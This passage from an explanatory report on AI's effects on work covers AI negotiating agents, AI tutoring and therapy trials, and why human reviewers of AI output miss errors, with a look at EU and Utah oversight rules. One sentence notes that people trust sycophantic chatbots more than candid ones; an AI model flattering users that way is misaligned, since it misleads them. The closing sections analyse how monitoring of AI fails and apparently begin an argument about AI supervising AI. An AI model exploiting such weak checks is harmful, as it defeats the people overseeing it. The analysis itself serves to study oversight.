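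Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had requested. Project Swap also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The MIT-led competition found larger effects from instructions, but its entrants had days to refine theirs, and all used the same model. An ordinary client probably can't make up for a weaker agent by writing "negotiate hard".

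In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, the weakest model, while changing the seller's model altered it by 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. Project Deal found similar effects on both sides, so this pattern may not hold for newer models. If it does, a shop with an excellent sales agent could gain a little from each of thousands of customers, however good their agents are.

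Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality. But cheap access to good agents could instead narrow the gap, since people already differ in how well they haggle and whether they can afford a lawyer. The outcome depends partly on whether the best agents remain expensive and whether clients can find out how good their own agent is.

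### Is negotiation still a weakness?

Some of the evidence against AI negotiators is out of date. The agents that gave away concessions and exceeded their budgets mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models are good at finding trades that benefit both sides, and they press their advantage, sometimes too hard.

Most tests of current models have AI on both sides. One is a Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). There is less evidence about how AI does against people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review, summarises a study in which groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Vaccaro and colleagues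 had 259 people bargain with agents from their competition, but were still collecting data to rank the agents when they wrote the paper.

A recent trial shows that AI can improve on deals people have negotiated themselves. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, an AI interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised one, which took effect only if both accepted it, as they did 87% of the time.

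After the carpenter and customer settle on $900, an AI representing both sides could discover that the customer needs the table sooner and propose $975 with delivery this week. Each side has less reason to hide information from this AI than from the other side's agent. The result therefore shows that AI can find trades people miss, but it doesn't show that AI can beat a skilled opponent.

In most of the simulations, researchers tell the agent exactly what each outcome is worth, so a perfect score would not show that it can find this out from a client. Clients may not know their own limits. The customer might say $1,000, then decide during the bargaining that the table isn't worth more than $850, or that they would pay extra for oak. An agent can ask about this, but someone who hired it to save time won't want to answer many questions.

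A bargaining score also doesn't show whether other people should believe an agent's threats and promises. Saying "this is my final offer" works only if the other side thinks the speaker will stick to it. Software could in principle commit more firmly than a person, because a customer could set an agent to refuse any price above $900 and show the carpenter the setting. But if the customer can change the setting the next morning, the carpenter has a good reason to wait. And the customer can rely on a promise from the carpenter's agent to deliver this week only if the carpenter has agreed to work overtime.

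## Relationship-based work: trust, care and commitment

Work is relationship-based when its success depends on trust, commitment or familiarity between particular parties. For example, a customer who has bought furniture from the same carpenter for ten years will usually believe a promise about delivery without asking how the carpenter will keep it. The UK Government Office for Science forecasts that people will keep their lead at forming relationships if AI progress slows. This is more plausible for some jobs than for others, because relationships matter to work for different reasons.

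### Three reasons a relationship can matter

Sometimes a worker needs knowledge of a person that takes time to build up. A maths teacher who has taught Amina for two years knows that Amina understands algebra but guesses when she sees a fraction. A new teacher could learn this from good notes, and so could an AI. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, notes that AI therapists can retain information about a user over time. Better models with access to the right records could remove this reason for keeping the same person, although much of what a teacher knows is never written down.

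Some work requires the client to trust the worker or be motivated by them. Amina may do her homework because she doesn't want to let her teacher down. A better AI might have the same effect, but that depends on how she responds to it, which nobody can tell from the quality of its explanations.

Sometimes clients want a person's attention for its own sake. When Amina wins a prize, she wants her teacher to be proud of her. A better model could write warmer congratulations, but they still wouldn't come from her teacher. AI could replace this part of the job only if Amina came to want something else.

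| Worker | Knowledge gained over time | Trust or motivation | A person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Which mistakes a pupil keeps making | The pupil works hard so as not to disappoint the teacher | The pupil wants the teacher to be proud |
| Therapist | What a patient said about their father in March | The patient tries a frightening exercise because the therapist thinks they can do it | The patient wants another person to know what happened |
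| Salesperson | Which machine broke down at the client's factory last year | The buyer believes a promise of quick repairs | Usually little, though some clients enjoy the lunches |
| Team leader | Who understands the old billing system | Staff go along with a plan they dislike | An employee wants a boss they respect to notice their effort |

We can tell these apart by imagining a replacement who knows everything the original worker knows. If the client is satisfied right away, they valued the relationship for the worker's knowledge. If they are satisfied only after coming to trust the replacement, they also valued trust. If they would still prefer the original worker when the results are identical, they want that person's attention. By this test, better AI threatens the salesperson's relationships most, because buyers mainly want good information and promises they can rely on.

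### Explaining a topic and getting a student to try

AI can already explain some subjects about as well as a human tutor. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took a test with questions like those in the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or up to two more correct answers out of 27. The gains from AI and human tutoring differed by only 0.6 points, close enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence. For the verbal questions alone, the results were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

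The human tutors were strangers too, and the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort. The experiment therefore compares AI with tutors who had no relationship with their students, and it covers only students who were willing to work, which many schoolchildren aren't.

Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching and measured their effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

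| Place | What teachers did | How much students used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools | Planned and led lessons around it | 69% reached the target of 12 hours | Maths scores up 0.26 SD |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Supervised practice sessions in which it was available | The typical student wrote to it on a third of practice days | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
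| University of Maryland | Made it available on the course website | About 15% ever used it | Grades down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes the first trial, which involved 1,763 maths students in 48 classrooms. In half the classrooms, teachers used Gemini for half of the lessons over eight weeks. The teachers set the aims and wrote opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teachers then led a class discussion. Students who started with stronger maths skills gained most. Google and Fab AI credit the teachers with providing the "relational foundation" for learning, but the trial had no group that used Gemini without a teacher, so it can't show how much the teachers contributed.

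In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two years following students who were behind in maths. School staff led small groups in which students practised on the website Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students wrote no more often. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

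Staff were present in both trials, so their presence alone doesn't explain the difference. Using the AI was part of the lesson in Sierra Leone, whereas students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help, which is hard for a 12-year-old who is embarrassed about not understanding fractions.

The university result is the hardest to interpret, though it looks like the strongest warning about AI tutors. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to offer an AI tutor or teach as usual. Students with access participated much less in the course's online activities. Those who used the tutor were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked the instructor fewer questions, which suggests that AI can displace contact with a teacher.

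Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used the tutor. Grades fell by 0.29 SD across all the courses. If the whole fall came from the students who used the tutor, their grades must have dropped by about 1.9 SD on average (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 3%. That is hard to believe, especially as about 40% of users had only one session. The fall may instead reflect chance differences between the instructors, or some effect on students who never opened the tool. Also, only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students rather than give them answers.

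Together, the trials suggest that teachers matter most for getting students to use AI well. The trials can't prove this, because they also differed in country, age group, software and length. A better test would randomly assign classes in the same schools to ordinary lessons, teacher-led lessons with AI, or the same AI without a teacher's direction.

Other studies also suggest this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by instructors raised learning by 0.32 SD, mostly measured in supervised exams on paper. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths program in which students in Arizona could talk to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, a high rate for educational software. Liu, who also led this study, suspects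 that the avatar made students want to use the program. If so, the software benefited from the teacher's existing relationship with students. But the study did not randomly assign students to use Goblins, and teachers also chose the problems, which may have helped.

AI can also weaken a teacher's influence without replacing the teacher. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a trial in Turkey in which researchers gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant. Those teachers used it mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found classes less enjoyable, interesting and important than the other teachers' students did. Exam results did not change overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. Alp Sungu, who led the trial, suspects that the materials lost the teachers' personal voice. The researchers didn't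 observe lessons or examine the materials, so poorer content could also explain the result.

### Therapy from a chatbot

A therapist also has to get patients to do things they would rather avoid. Researchers measure part of this as the "therapeutic alliance", the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement about goals and tasks.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a chatbot called Therabot, while another 104 had no access to it. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of eating disorders. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

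These percentages compare users with themselves before treatment, and some of them would have improved anyway. The control group received no therapy from the researchers, so the trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. The trial also relied on staff to keep users safe. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a company's blog post, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over users' suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice.

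*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a later trial that did include human therapy. Researchers in Israel randomly assigned distressed university students to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students who used the AI had lower anxiety than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Those who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also used it more. But group therapy is a limited comparison, because the therapist has to divide their attention and some anxious students may find a group frightening.

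In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, however, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot, and found no significant differences between the groups. The trial was small, so it could have missed a real benefit.

### When people know that AI wrote the reply

A patient might improve less if they know that no human is listening. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) summarises earlier related studies. In one, readers who didn't know who had written replies to people with everyday mental health problems rated ChatGPT's replies at least as authentic, professional and practical as human ones. When another study disclosed the source, ratings of the human replies rose, while ratings of the AI's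 replies barely changed.

In that study, AI did worse relative to people because readers gave extra credit for human authorship. This makes sense if part of the value of a kind message is that someone took the trouble to write it. But a patient who needs help may react differently from a reader who is judging replies.

Patients' beliefs can affect treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which patients with social anxiety all took the same drug, but researchers told some of them it was a placebo. The response rate in that group was less than a third of the rate among patients who knew what they were taking.

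To see whether beliefs about AI have a similar effect, Hlynsson and colleagues ran a trial with 263 Swedish adults who had social anxiety. Most took a nine-week online course with weekly written feedback from either a therapist or an AI. A psychologist checked every AI message but never changed one. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about the source of their feedback and misled the other half, who had agreed that this might happen. Of two further groups, one took the course without feedback and the other waited for treatment.

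On a scale from 0 to 68, where a higher score means worse symptoms, average scores fell from about 40 to the high 20s with either kind of feedback. Scores were about 1 point worse with AI feedback, but the true difference could be anything from 4 points better to 6 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of more than 3.3 points would matter, so they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good. Neither the real source of the feedback nor the stated one detectably affected symptoms or the alliance.

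The trial is weaker evidence about relationships than this suggests. Participants who were told that a person wrote their feedback weren't convinced, giving an average rating of 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). People who got no feedback improved about as much as those who did, and if the weekly messages made no difference, it could hardly matter who wrote them. Many participants also dropped out, particularly from the group without feedback, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

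The participants' preferences are more informative. Before treatment, 49% preferred feedback from a person, 13% preferred AI and 37% had no preference. When the researchers offered afterwards to reveal the real source of their feedback, only about 20% wanted to know.

### Attachment to AI

People can also become attached to an AI. Therabot's users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, had not expected them to "almost treat the software like a friend". He thinks they felt comfortable partly because a bot wouldn't judge them, so the lack of a person may have been an advantage for these users.

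This is evidence against the claim that people can form relationships only with other people, and it suggests that AI can provide some of the trust that helps therapy work. It doesn't show that the trust is deserved, since people tend to trust sycophantic chatbots more than candid ones. A company can also change or withdraw the model that a patient has confided in for a year.

Attachment to a chatbot does not show that AI can replace a person's attention. Suppose a widower feels less lonely because he talks to a chatbot every evening, and his daughter also phones every Sunday. If he found out that software had been imitating her voice on the calls, he would probably feel cheated, even if they had cheered him up just as much. He wanted his daughter to think of him and give up part of her Sunday, and a more convincing imitation would not give him that.

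Preferences can change, though, and not everyone wants a human therapist. Many people can't get one. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. AI could therefore do much of this work without replacing therapists or winning over people who would rather see one.

### Who needs a meeting if AI writes the plan?

A team leader's relationships matter partly because colleagues have to agree on what to do. Andrey Fradkin, a host of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, calls this the "meeting problem". He argues that even if AI writes excellent reports, people would still have to coordinate, build consensus and make decisions, which is much of office work.

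Suppose a team leader spends 10 hours writing a plan to launch a product, and six people discuss it in four one-hour meetings. This takes 34 hours of work, 24 of them in meetings. If AI writes the plan in a few minutes, the company saves about 29% of those hours. It may save less if plans become so easy to write that people produce more of them to discuss.

One reply is that AI agents could coordinate with each other instead. People spend much of a meeting sharing information, such as when the engineers will finish and what the sales team has promised. Their agents could exchange these facts overnight and suggest a date, much as agents traded goods for Anthropic's employees. If agents made two of the four meetings unnecessary, the launch would need 12 hours of human work instead of 34.

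The other two meetings may be harder to remove. If an engineer's agent accepts an early launch, she hasn't personally agreed to work the weekends it requires. She may do it more willingly if she has heard the reasons, objected and won a concession from someone she trusts. Only people can give a leader this kind of commitment, and someone still has to be accountable for the decision.

But agents could also do the engineering and the marketing, which would leave fewer people to persuade. The team needed most of its meetings only to coordinate six people's work. If one person can run the launch with a group of agents, those meetings are unnecessary, even if AI never learns to build consensus. Fradkin's argument therefore holds for a team leader's job only as long as the company needs a team for some other reason.

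Relationships with people outside the company would last longer. A hospital that buys a scanner may need its doctors, technicians and finance staff to agree, and the seller's agents can't reduce the number of people who must be convinced. The hospital's own agent could compare prices and repair records, so a salesperson would have less to explain, but the doctors might still want to meet the person who promises to fix the scanner on a Sunday night.

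## Whether a human in the loop catches the errors

People also stay in the loop for work that doesn't require a relationship. A tax adviser who has an AI prepare routine returns still reads and signs each one, because even a good agent makes some mistakes and the adviser is responsible for them. The client is safer only if the adviser finds those mistakes, and a signature doesn't prove that the adviser checked for them.

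### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that would reveal a mistake, the skill to recognise it, time to look for it, authority to reject the output and a reason to use that authority. If any of these is missing, the review may add nothing.

| What is missing | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The adviser sees the finished return but not the client's bank statements | Rent that the AI left out looks the same as no rent |
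| Skill | A trainee checks a home sale without knowing the residence rule | The client claims a tax break they can't have |
| Time | The firm allows 3 minutes for a check that takes 15 | The adviser glances at the totals and signs |
| Authority | A partner can file the return over the adviser's objection | The mistake reaches the tax authority anyway |
| A reason | The firm pays a bonus for each approval and never traces mistakes back | The adviser stops looking for trouble |

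Reviewers can easily overlook missing information because everything they see may agree. In DAYJOB's fund task, a manager who checked the faulty reports against the emailed price table would have found that they matched and approved an error of $25.7 million.

The open-source maintainers in METR's study were well equipped to review code because they knew their projects, and they couldn't be swayed by trust or distrust of AI because they didn't know which changes came from it. They caught faults that automated tests had missed. But they also turned down some human-written changes that the same projects had once accepted, so careful review also rejects some good work.

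An employer can learn very little from an approval record alone about whether a reviewer catches errors. In the Swedish trial of online therapy, a psychologist checked every AI message and never changed one. The messages may all have been fine, or the checks may have become a formality. An employer could find out by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

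### When delegation pays

Even a well-equipped reviewer costs money. An employer pays for the AI and the check every time, and for a repair only when the work isn't acceptable as it stands. Delegating a task therefore pays if

*A* + *C* + *p* × *R* < *H*

where *A* is the cost of running the AI, *C* the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the output needs repair, *R* the cost of the repair and *H* the cost of having a person do the task from the start.

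Suppose a tax return takes an adviser an hour, which costs the firm $60. The AI prepares it for $2, a 15-minute check costs $15, one return in five has a mistake, and each repair costs $60. The average cost per return is then 2 + 15 + 0.2 × 60, or $29. Delegation would still save money if up to about 72% of the returns needed repair.

At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues found that every result needed revision or deserved rejection, so *p* was 1. Such a draft can save time only if finding and fixing its faults is quicker than doing the work from scratch. The Epoch researcher who gave up on Claude's article after two rounds of comments decided that fixing it would not be quicker than writing it.

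The inequality assumes that the check finds every mistake. Suppose the adviser catches only 60% of them, and each missed mistake costs the firm $1,000 in penalties and lost business. Of every 100 returns, 20 are faulty. The adviser corrects 12 and misses 8, which raises the average cost to about $104 a return.

Advisers who work alone also make mistakes, so their work costs the firm more than $60 a return. If 5% of their returns contain an error that nobody finds, the true cost is $110. Delegation then saves the firm about $6 a return, but the share of clients who get a faulty return rises from 5% to 8%. If each mistake also cost the client $300, doing the returns by hand would be cheaper overall, but the firm has no reason to count the client's loss.

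### Why better AI makes each catch more expensive

Suppose the firm switches to a much better model. Faults fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 returns, and the adviser, who now rarely sees one, catches 30% of them instead of 60%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Returns checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty returns | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 3 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 7 |
| Cost of checking, at $15 each | $15,000 | $15,000 |
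| Checking cost per error caught | $250 | $5,000 |

Clients are much safer with the new model, even though the adviser has become worse at spotting mistakes. But the firm now pays 20 times as much for each error the adviser catches. At that price, the review loses money if a missed error costs $1,000, but is still cheap if it costs $50,000, as a wrong drug dose might.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the adviser's objections. If the adviser wrongly objects to 2% of the sound returns, 60 of 78 objections are right with the old model, but only 3 of 23 with the new one. Colleagues who learn that most objections are wrong may start to overrule them, and the adviser then loses authority as well.

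Checking fewer returns might work better. Suppose the firm can pick out 100 risky returns that contain eight of the ten faults, and the adviser catches 60% of those because faults are more common in this group. The firm would then catch about five faults for $1,500, compared with three for $15,000. It would need a way to predict which returns have faults, and other AI systems might provide one.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

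The fall from 60% to 30% is an assumption, but older research gives reason to expect something like it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants and aircraft where computers handled routine control and a person watched for trouble. Studies of vigilance had found that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

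Bainbridge's deeper point is that the human monitor has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company automated the plant because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for the computer.

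This argument is weaker for work that is easier to check than to do, such as code with good tests. It applies fully to advice, diagnosis and research plans, where spotting a bad answer takes much the same expertise as producing a good one.

Attentive reviewers can also let errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence should make them doubt it. For example, an adviser might notice that the AI left out a client's rent but assume the omission was correct.

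Automation bias is hard to tell from justified trust just by watching what people do. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. That might be bias, or they might have learned which tasks are safe to run without approving each step. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know when the AI was wrong and whether the user had a fair chance of noticing.

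### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

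When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. The last column gives the score a person would get if they always knew whether to trust the AI's answer or their own, assuming their errors and the AI's were independent.

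| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Participants scored 69% on the hotel reviews, but would have scored 73% if they had accepted every answer from the AI. They must therefore have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. This misplaced doubt is the opposite of automation bias. On the bird task, the same kind of participants could tell when the AI was wrong and came close to the best possible score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

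A warning to "be sceptical of the AI" could therefore do harm if the reviewer can't tell good answers from bad ones. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's explanations or its stated confidence made no significant difference.

These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today, because the AI systems were much weaker than current ones and about 85% of the results involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, though the gain could be due to chance. But if the pattern holds, the unfavourable case becomes more common as AI becomes better at the task than more of the people who check it.

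How people and AI combine their judgements also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out.

An approver who reads the AI's answer first can lose this advantage. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20% of cases and an AI in 10%, independently. If the doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, they will disagree in at least 26% of cases, and those cases include at least 80% of the AI's errors. A second doctor can then review only the disagreements. But the first doctor still has to do the whole task, so the hospital gains accuracy without saving time.

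### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also lose skills they once had. Bainbridge points out that experienced operators gradually lose their skill at running a plant if they only monitor it. Yet when the automatic control fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, and the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reports a concern that automation at the time depended on supervisors who had once run plants by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

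Colonoscopy may provide a recent example. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies they did without it.

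The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the comparison leaves out colonoscopies done with AI.

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again, as with long division, which few accountants can still do quickly. But a reviewer needs much of the skill that the AI has replaced, and so does anyone who has to take over when the system is down.

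Bainbridge's remedy is regular practice, either on a simulator or by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The tax adviser could prepare every tenth return without AI. In the earlier example, AI did 24 hours of the adviser's weekly work, which saved 18 hours after checking. Doing a tenth of that work by hand would cut the saving to about 16 hours and give the firm a sample of human work to compare with the AI's. A firm may find even two hours a week hard to justify if its competitors skip this practice, because the harm from lost skill appears only years later.

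### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

Checking takes up only some of the time that automation frees. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb analyse jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one task done badly can ruin the whole. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the rest.

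Suppose a lawyer has nine hours for a case and spends three each on reviewing documents, planning a strategy and negotiating. If the quality of a task that gets *t* hours is *t*/(*t* + 1), each task scores 0.75. The quality of the whole service is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42.

If AI reviews the documents as well as the lawyer, the lawyer has 4.5 hours for each remaining task. The quality of each rises to 0.82, and the quality of the service rises to 0.50, a gain of 19%. The service would improve even if the AI were somewhat worse than the lawyer at reviewing documents. With a review score of 0.65, the quality of the service would still be 0.44. Better document review also makes a good negotiation worth more, because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together.

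Checking reduces this benefit. If the lawyer spends all three freed hours checking the AI's document review and finds nothing to correct, the quality of the service falls back to 0.42. In the model, only time limits the quality of the lawyer's work. If the lawyer used to get strategy ideas from reading the documents, an extra hour and a half of planning may not make up for no longer reading them.

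More valuable work does not guarantee the lawyer's job or pay. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that firms might still need fewer lawyers. Firms may also adopt several tools at once, because automating one task changes the return from automating another. When a firm could plausibly automate the whole job, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the lawyer contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing the lawyer.

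### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and stop the system safely. The text mentions automation bias by name and requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

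These requirements cover information and authority well. Another part of the Act covers skill by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose competent, trained overseers. Article 14 itself sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. An employer could give a recruiter full authority to overrule the software but also require them to get through 400 applications by five o'clock.

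The 2025 legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of this bias. A court can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether a recruiter had it in mind while using the system.

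The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, two people together miss 16%, compared with 40% for one person alone. But the second person may add very little if both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

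None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

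### Utah's staged withdrawal of the doctor

Utah is testing how quickly it can relax human review. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample once a week.

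The doctor is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. Later reviews come too late to stop a bad prescription, but they can catch it before it does much harm. That makes sense for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and the AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance.

The cost of doctors' reviews probably makes the early stage hard to sustain. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the first month's fee.

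The early stages can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error in one prescription in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% among 100 patients and about 39% among 500, and the doctor would still have to notice it.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with each other, or whether they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. An older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, provides better evidence on the first point. In early data from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with that AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

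The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still objected to the Doctronic pilot in an April letter, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly, consults specialists in the field and allows only a limited trial. The state has since added outside checks of the company's data and taken one drug off the list.

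A third pilot loosens review only if doctors agree with the AI often enough. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a company called Legion to have a doctor check its AI's first 250 requests in advance, with agreement above 98%, or at most four disagreements. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after the fact, with agreement above 99%, or at most nine disagreements, before the company moves to monthly samples. This rule is better than counting patients alone because a system that does badly can't move to looser review. But a doctor who approves everything would help it pass, so the test works only if the doctors check the requests carefully.

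### Blame without control

A person who can't catch the errors may still take the blame for them. If a firm gives its adviser three minutes for each return and the adviser misses a mistake, the firm can point out that a qualified adviser approved the return. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the adviser takes the blame, which protects the firm and its software.

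Rules that require human oversight can encourage this, because they give companies an easy way to look responsible. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over it.

One response is to hold the company liable no matter who signed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars its terms of service from excluding or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A company that has to pay in any case gains less by blaming its doctor and has more reason to give the doctor enough time. But Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system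 also needs approval under federal law, which a state can't waive.

Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that the rules give reviewers leverage with their employers. A recruiter with 400 applications and no time to read them can tell the employer that the law requires effective oversight. This helps only if the recruiter dares to complain and a regulator would act on the complaint. Removing the recruiter altogether would also leave a rejected applicant with nobody to question.

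The criticism therefore applies most strongly to rules that require only a person's approval. A regulator could ask employers to show how long each review takes, how often reviewers overrule the AI and how many planted mistakes they find. If the recruiter found two of 50 planted mistakes, the employer would have to change the workload or stop counting the approval as a safeguard, and would have little reason to blame the recruiter for missing another mistake.

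## What the uneven profile means for overseeing AI

A regulator can test a recruiter with planted mistakes because somebody already knows where the mistakes are. Nobody has such a key for most of what AI agents do, and a company that runs thousands of them will want other AI systems to do much of the checking. That works only if AI supervises about as well as it acts. One argument that it may not has five steps:

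1. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are cheap to check.
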